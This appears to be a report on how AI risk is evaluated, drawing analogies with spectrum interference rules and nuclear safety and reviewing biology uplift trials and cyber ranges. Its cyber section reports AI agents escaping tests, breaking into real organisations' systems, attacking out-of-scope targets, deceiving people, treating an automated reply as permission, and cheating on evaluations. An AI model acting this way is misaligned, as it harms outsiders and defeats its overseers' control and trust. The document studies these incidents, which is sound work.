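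Ordinary mistakes matter too. Between an early version of the study and the 2017 paper, the team found an error in its description of the dish's antenna. De Vries wants analysts to publish their data, methods and code so that others can catch such errors. He also asked what a government should do if it finds an error in the calculations behind zones already written into phone companies' licences, and offered several answers without choosing one.

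### Radar zones and the test of experience

In 2015, NTIA engineers recalculated exclusion zones for military radars near 3.5 GHz. For Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, they worked out how often interference would exceed an interference-to-noise ratio (I/N) of −6 dB with no zone and with zones of 1 to 4 km. They allowed interference to exceed that threshold 5 per cent of the time. De Vries pointed out that they had in effect carried out a risk assessment without calling it one. Their approach lets an official see how much each extra kilometre reduces the frequency of excess interference, which a single pass-or-fail result does not show.

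The rules for sharing the band with Navy ships still depend on a pessimistic model of how far signals travel. For a radar 200 km out at sea, the system that manages sharing has to consider powerful transmitters as far as 450 km inland. *Improving Spectrum Sharing Interference Criteria* traces the model's long-distance predictions to sparse measurements from the 1950s. At shorter range, the model ignores buildings and treats Manhattan as flat, bare ground. Measured losses in a city averaged 29.8 dB more than the model predicted, a factor of nearly 1,000 in power.

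By 2022 neither the Navy nor the satellite operators in the band had reported any interference. The survey suggests that the rules may overprotect them. The lack of reports is consistent with that, but also with rules that are just strict enough. It can't show how far a regulator could relax the rules, because nobody has observed what happens under looser ones.

Measuring the interference directly, including interference too weak to cause a complaint, would give a better answer. *Impact of Deployment of Mobile Services on Meteorological Operations in 1695-1710 MHz* (Navarro, 2017) describes the US weather agency's plan to monitor the signals reaching the weather dishes and compare the readings with lost data and phone traffic. Engineers could then correct the model whether it was wasting frequencies or allowing interference.

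### How nuclear regulators allowed both methods

Reactor owners have to show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating if a pipe broke. From the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prescribed conservative assumptions for this calculation. In 1988 it also began to accept *best-estimate* calculations, which are meant to predict what would actually happen.

An owner who chose the second method had to compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the safety limits. This method applies the caution to the final result, so a regulator can see how much there is and cautious assumptions don't compound. Owners who lacked the evidence or didn't want the extra work could still use the prescribed method. In 1995, as de Vries recounts, the commission went further and encouraged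 wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its safety decisions.

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

A realistic model needs data on how often the relevant conditions occur, and evidence that its predictions match events. AI evaluators can collect some frequency data by repeating a test and counting the successes, although a small number of attempts leaves a wide range of possible success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Developers can also count suspicious requests on their own services, much as CableLabs used records from working access points. Those counts miss people who use downloaded or stolen models, and attackers may behave differently once a new ability becomes available.

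Murray and colleagues had to rely on the opinions of real and simulated experts for the other quantities in a model of misuse, such as the chance of completing each step of an attack. A Monte Carlo simulation cannot turn those opinions into measured frequencies.

Evidence of the second kind is even scarcer, since evaluators can't check their predictions against experiments as reactor owners do. For now, a realistic model of AI misuse is more useful for finding which assumptions matter most than for setting a threshold. A developer could apply the nuclear rule to such a model, keeping pessimistic values by default and replacing one only when it has measured something more accurate. For example, it might have good data on how often its filters stop known jailbreaks, but none on how many attackers would invent new ones.

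## Biology: test scores against trials with people

In biology, researchers have begun to measure what people can do with an AI model instead of asking experts to estimate it. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so developers infer the danger from proxies. The first large laboratory trial, published in February 2026, suggests that developers overestimated the danger from novices using 2025 models.

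### From a test score to a dangerous novice

Developers rely mainly on three proxies. Written questions test what a model knows. In troubleshooting tests, the model gets a description of an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and has to say what to do. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question the model at length and judge how much it would help someone who meant harm.

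Models do very well on many of the written tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Concluding from such a score that a novice could now make a dangerous virus requires the pessimistic assumption that the novice could act on the answers. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to tell a good answer from a bad one, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The novice would also have to get the materials and do the work by hand.

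This gap mattered less when models scored below experts. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through one, so a low score was useful evidence of safety. METR argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk, now that models beat experts on most of them.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises usually end as soon as the model produces harmful content, before anyone has asked whether a person could use it. Reports of these exercises also rarely include what the same person could have achieved with a search engine, so they don't measure uplift. Test builders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) share the concern, and write in *SecureBio AI* that their team spent much of 2025 on tests of whether a model expands people's ability to do harm, rather than whether it knows biology.

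### Novices at a computer

The gap depends partly on whether novices can get correct answers from a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written and computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. For each problem, participants had either several leading models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four sets of problems for which the team had expert scores.

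The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so even on written tasks, a model's own score tended to overstate what these participants could achieve with its help. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

CSIS cites another study of written work, in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus. (Odds are successes divided by failures. If 10 people in 100 succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 in 100 succeeded with the model.) No one in either study was asked to carry out a plan.

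### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

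Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a stated goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials to use. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), which together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

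Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. These figures count as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5, and was significant. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step.

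Assembling DNA went worse. People who used the models put in their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

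Zhang and colleagues' result differs sharply from this one, even though the two studies used many of the same models. This suggests that the difficulty lay largely in applying the advice at the bench. However, one study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks, and the DNA task shows that bad advice was also a problem.

### What the interval rules out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to distinguish a modest effect from none. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would finish with the internet and 40.4 per cent with models. At the internet group's low completion rate, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models had no effect.

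Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent *credible interval* of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies in this interval. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

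The interval for a typical task ranges from models hindering novices to helping them considerably, although the team put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. A very large average benefit is unlikely given this interval. If 6.6 per cent of novices can complete the core sequence unaided, 2.35 times as many would be about 15 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with models more than doubling the number of successful novices, but most novices would still have failed.

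Multiplying the benefit for one task across a chain of tasks would also be a mistake. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, more than twice the 1.32 that the team estimated for the core sequence. A real attack would have more steps, and the trial can't show how the benefits would combine across them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a stricter way to read a result that shows no significant difference. They propose that evaluators first state the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase, and then test whether the data exclude it. The trial's data exclude a fivefold increase for the core sequence, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This is reassuring about novices like these using mid-2025 models.

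Whether five is the right number is a separate judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. The median answers therefore suggest that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of such an outbreak.

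The same people had expected models to help much more in the trial than they did. Their median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with models. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent respectively, and superforecasters' the most accurate, at 8 and 16. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The trial is good evidence that the experts were too worried about what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025.

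### Why the trial can't serve as a worst case

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Several conditions of the trial probably made the models look less useful than they could be. Participants had four hours of training in AI use, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. They could not study at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could spend a year on the work and learn to use the models well.

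The trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which probably made the completion rates too high. But both groups had the same supplies, so the ratio between their rates isn't necessarily too high. If models can also help people set up a laboratory, the trial didn't measure that benefit.

The models used in the trial are also old. METR counts four new leading models released while it was running, and one of them, GPT-5, reached participants with about two weeks left. No team appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. But the same people had overestimated the results of the first trial, and forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so this forecast is a poor substitute for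 running the trial again.

### Developers' own trials and cut-offs

Developers have run smaller trials with people and reported them in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

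Anthropic ran a broader set of tests for Claude Mythos 5, whose system card appeared in June 2026. The company released the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. With a comparison group that small, one person's result changes the group's success rate by 33 percentage points. In a biology trial, five teams of three, each including a biologist and an expert in using AI, planned a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

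Anthropic also set a cut-off for each automated test, above which it considers the model's ability notable.

| Test | Cut-off | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Getting past suppliers' checks on DNA orders | All 10 targets, for the lower level of concern | 2 of 10 |
| Designing and predicting RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed on both measures |
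| Predicting whether a virus's shell will assemble | An existing specialised model's score | Passed |

None of these cut-offs corresponds to a known chance of harm. A model that matches the experts' average on the image questions gets about a fifth of the marks, and nobody has shown that a model with that score makes a novice dangerous. Minor factors can also move a score across a cut-off. Mythos 5 scored below 0.80 on the first long task, where its predecessor had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out details that earned marks, not to a loss of ability.

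The most worrying result came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three from other fields, each worked with an expert in using AI and had access to Mythos 5. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

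Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good at the exercise, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. The 72.5 days is also an estimate.

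### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches **CB-1** if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches **CB-2** if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

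The company treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it says it can't be fully confident that it has. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was weak at generating original ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It also tended to make over-optimistic plans, and reviewers had to make it revise them. Yet Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

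Both judgements can be true because CB-2 concerns replacing experts, not helping them. As an invented example, suppose a state laboratory has the specialist it needs and a 10 per cent chance of success, and a model raises that chance to 20 per cent. The danger from that laboratory has doubled, but the model has not reached CB-2 because it has not replaced the specialist. It would reach CB-2 if it gave a 10 per cent chance to a laboratory that could not recruit the specialist.

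A good argument for drawing the line there is that few groups can recruit a world-leading specialist, so a model that replaces one could greatly increase the number of groups able to attempt such a weapon. But the groups that already have specialists are the most likely to succeed, and the threshold does not cover a large increase in the danger they pose. An official who heard only that the model had not crossed CB-2 could easily conclude that it gave such groups little help.

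Besides assessing the model against the threshold, Anthropic added filters to the public version that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted researchers access without those filters. It judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of accessing the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it.

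Later decisions followed the same pattern. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the model's public version. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but was unsure how much it might speed up those who already had expertise.

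### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, developers have used exam results as a proxy for a much harder task. The model supplies advice, but an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and the intent to kill people. CSIS argues that AI can't replace the materials and physical experiments that a biological weapon requires. The trial supports the point about skill, since most participants failed even when given a laboratory.

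Neither test scores nor trials with people measure whether anyone intends to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's reports on misuse provide a little evidence of intent. The company said in an Associated Press story, carried by the Florida radio station WDBO, that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This suggests that some people try, but the claim is the company's own and doesn't establish how close anyone came to succeeding.

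The other reading is that trials come too late and test the wrong people. A trial measures the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but one unusually able person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one novice in 1,000 would succeed with a model's help and fail without it, a trial that gave the model to 77 people would have about a 7 per cent chance of including such a person. A million users would include about 1,000. A larger trial of novices would be more likely to include one, but would still leave out trained scientists. METR notes that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

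The criticism of benchmarks is strongest for novices, where researchers now have a direct measurement, and weakest for experts, who already have some of the skills and materials that novices lack. The reassuring result for novices therefore cannot be assumed to hold for experts. The lack of a trial with experts is not evidence of danger either, and the tests that Anthropic used instead involved very few people.

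Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to make trials with people a standard part of safety testing. They would have each trial compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They measure uplift by dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. This ratio is easy to understand, but it can mislead when few people succeed unaided. An increase from one success in a million attempts to five counts as fivefold, the same as an increase from 5 per cent to 25. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Also reporting the difference in success rates would avoid most of this problem.

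They also propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, so that developers could save new trials for the cases that look dangerous. But with so few large trials, there is little to base the prediction on.

The main obstacle to running more trials is time, not cost. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But the trial took four people more than a year, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. If a trial revealed a danger, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, unless it was an open-weight model.

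## Cyber attacks: test networks against defended systems

A model can attack a simulated company network by itself, often in less than a day, so cyber evaluators don't need volunteers or a year of laboratory time and can repeat the test as often as they can afford. Making the target realistic is harder. Most simulated networks have had nobody defending them, while a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut them out.

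### From puzzles to company networks

AISI has made its cyber tests harder in stages since 2023. It first questioned models in a chat window, then moved to *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

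AISI gives models less computation on the narrow tasks than an attacker could use. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI wants to estimate the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Without a tight limit on computation, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate this figure. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the models could do for an attacker who used more computation.

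AISI built cyber ranges to test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. Puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas an intruder in a company network has to link dozens of steps across many machines. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

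Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, their results would still differ by three or more successes about 26 per cent of the time. "Cooling Tower", a range focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

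The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the result didn't necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems.

### What the early ranges left out

In both ranges, the model started with access to the network. The designers had arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so a route existed, but the model had to find it. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That July, AISI noted in a comparison of open-weight and closed models that its ranges still had the same gaps.

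The missing alarms could make a large difference. Suppose each of 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. A model capable of completing every step would finish the attack only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the chance per step were 1 per cent, it would finish 72 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent, only 3 per cent. Tests on undefended ranges can't show which of these figures is closest to the truth. The chance of being stopped depends partly on whether the attacker avoids the steps most likely to raise an alarm, and on whether anyone reads the alarms.

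Models can also score well by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer before treating a high score as evidence of hacking ability.

### Adding the defences

Strong security settings make it harder to break in, while people or software that respond to an attack can remove an intruder who is already inside. Researchers have mostly tested these two kinds of defence separately.

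Zero Energy tests the first kind. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's NCSC helped review its design. Engadget reports that it took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The stronger settings may have helped stop GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not stop either Astra model. The median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

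Zero Energy differs from most real networks in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. All its systems are on the company's own premises. AISI calls this unusual because most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, Help Net Security reports. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, which probably made it easier to attack than a fully updated network. But Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it may still be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The next version will test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside, according to AISI plans quoted by Mathur. That should show how much the Astra models benefited from the router fault that let them reach internal services immediately.

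*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the second kind of defence. The researchers ran AI attackers against networks of up to about 30 machines, first with no defenders and then with other AI models defending. The attackers' success ranged from 41 to 100 per cent across the tests without defenders, and from 0 to 55 per cent with them. In a simulated military network, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines throughout the 48-minute test. With the same defender on a company network, the attacker still broke in, but took three times as long to do so and captured 45 per cent fewer machines.

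These results are good evidence that a test without defenders can greatly overstate an attacker's chances, but they don't give evaluators a correction factor for Zero Energy. The strongest attacker in the study was Opus 4.6, which later models have overtaken, and few companies have an AI model guarding every network around the clock. The outcome also depended heavily on whether the defenders' monitoring could detect the intruder.

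Automated protection on individual machines is a weaker safeguard. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that leading models sometimes got past it. Nobody appears to have published a test of a model as capable as Astra against a security team that responds to its attacks. A company with such a team therefore has no direct measurement of its risk.

### The argument that scores don't measure risk

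*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), by two researchers at the technology company Cisco, argues that evaluators cannot know how much risk a model creates if they measure only its ability. Even a perfectly defended test network would not answer this objection, which is the paper's main one. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will happen and what the consequences will be. A hacking score identifies the hazard but gives only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency, which also depends on whether attackers decide to use the model.

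According to them, attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to attack for the first time.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models write such messages cheaply and well. Another count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group that compiled it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, the effort of writing emails probably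 hadn't been limiting it.

A test can also measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, how convincing a model's emails are is a poor measure of the model's value to those scammers. The phishing data are weaker evidence about harm, because they count attacks without measuring whether each one became more effective. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models.

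Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that security researchers had made this mistake before. For a decade, researchers had studied altered images that fool image-recognition systems, and thousands of papers cited the early work. The pair found no documented case of an attacker using the mathematical method at the centre of that research to cause harm in a working system.

For their own case study, the two researchers asked models 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might put to a chat assistant. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. The researchers concluded that this use posed a moderate risk, because it gave attackers limited advantages and had limited potential for harm.

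### What later models have changed

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study reflected the fact that attackers at the time were known to use models for basic help, not as autonomous hackers. None of their questions covered breaking into a network or moving between machines inside one. By the end of 2026, models could move between machines inside a network by themselves, so a moderate rating based on question-and-answer help no longer describes what leading models can offer an attacker.

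The assumption that attackers need skill is also weaker now. In early 2025 an attacker needed moderate technical expertise to use a model in an intrusion. More recently, AISI gave the Astra models a goal and no further guidance, and they devised and tested their own approaches. Someone without expertise would still need access to a network and a model without its safeguards. The difficulty of getting such a model may not last, because AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI warned that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the recent jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

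The economic argument has held up better, but it no longer suggests that the risk is low. At Zero Energy's median cost, the computation for attacks on a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected that kind of scaling to attract both criminals and states. An attacker would still need a foothold in each network, and any of those networks might have defenders. Their framework is therefore still useful for deciding what to measure, although some of the values they put into it are out of date.

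At least one well-resourced group had already adopted AI agents by late 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. It said the attackers had Claude do most of the work, made a few important decisions themselves, and broke into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings, so the attackers had to check them.

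The campaign undermines the assumption that real attackers would use models only as assistants. It is also a counterexample to the expectation that skilled groups would have little use for AI at first, although it can't show how much Claude added to what the group achieved. The account comes from Anthropic, which could see the activity because the attackers used its service. Anthropic would not have had the same view of an attacker running a downloaded model.

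Public reports of later attacks often contain too little detail to settle such questions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes a late 2026 attack on British welfare services as AI-assisted. The attack disrupted services for at least five days, and the government had not yet said who was responsible. Until investigators establish what the AI did, the attack is evidence of serious harm but not of how much a model contributed to it.

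### When the tests reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI agents attacked real systems during tests by developers or evaluators. OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

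In AISI's tests, agents also took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, AISI had connected agents to the live internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model, which are separate systems that detect and block harmful requests. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

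The software developer Simon Willison thought this "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. He is right that these conditions made the incident much more likely, and AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that configuration errors had also sometimes led the agents to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge had no permitted solution.

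But AISI had chosen those conditions itself and still did not anticipate how far the agents would go. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI said that such deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". The incident is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that an agent will attack outsiders only if asked to. It also shows a danger of realistic tests, since the internet connection that made this one more like a real attack put people outside it at risk.

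The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. That rate applies to one difficult challenge, with that mix of models and those instructions. AISI reported this challenge because something had gone wrong, so it would be a mistake to apply the rate to all cyber tests, let alone to customers' everyday use.

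For the other incidents, we don't know how many comparable runs stayed within bounds. Three breaches in a hundred runs would suggest a very different problem from three in a million. Breaches may also be underreported, since a developer that doesn't check its records may never learn that an agent has left the test.

### From live incidents to a simulation

AISI could estimate such rates more safely by simulating the outside world too. In September 2026 it published a test in which agents were given a security task but could also attack simulated software projects outside its scope. With OpenAI's classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on one of these projects in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked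 simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Although the vague reply arguably invited the attacks, an agent that takes an ambiguous answer as consent is a realistic concern because people may leave agents to work unattended.

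AISI was mainly unsure whether the agents had noticed that the environment was simulated. A model may attack more freely if it believes nobody can be hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test. The 29.2 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do in the same situation outside a simulation. Help Net Security reports that AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks in the real world.

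OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, OpenAI also said at launch that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. Socket criticised the launch announcement for omitting outside findings that Astra had attempted simulated attacks on software projects, though OpenAI did include the findings in the model's system card.

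Both sets of results can be accurate, because they measure behaviour in different situations. OpenAI may have corrected the kind of misbehaviour it already knew about while a related kind remained, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. The reversal shows that a developer can't safely rank two models by a single test of whether they stay within their instructions.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the attacks that AISI saw. To estimate how often the released product would complete one, an analyst would have to multiply the 29.2 per cent rate in the simulation by how often ordinary work presents such an opportunity and by how often the safeguards fail to stop the attempt. If, for illustration, one task in 10,000 presented the opportunity and the safeguards missed 5 per cent of attempts, the result would be about 1.5 attacks per million tasks (0.0001 × 0.292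 × 0.05). If the safeguards missed half the attempts, it would be about 15 per million. The calculation covers only unintended attacks, because someone who wanted the agent to attack would create the opportunity.

When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, TRT Haber reports. OpenAI said the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber help, and that people who wanted broader access had to pass an additional security review. The safety of the release therefore depends on how well those protections and the review work.

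## Aircraft altimeters and 5G

Cyber evaluators must choose between testing a model with its protections off and judging the product people use. Radio regulators faced a similar choice when mobile companies began running 5G networks near the frequencies that aircraft use to measure their height. The law let the companies' transmitters cause far more interference than they normally did, and the mobile and aviation industries disagreed about which level to assume.

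### What a radio altimeter does

A radio altimeter, also called a radar altimeter, sends a weak signal towards the ground and calculates the aircraft's height from the echo. In a common design, the transmitter's frequency sweeps steadily up and down. At a height of 100 metres, the echo takes about two-thirds of a microsecond to return, and by then the transmitter has moved to a slightly different frequency. The difference between the two frequencies gives the height. Redman, Fox and colleagues explain in *Radar Altimeter Interference Contextualization* (2026) that no other instrument on board measures height above terrain and obstacles.

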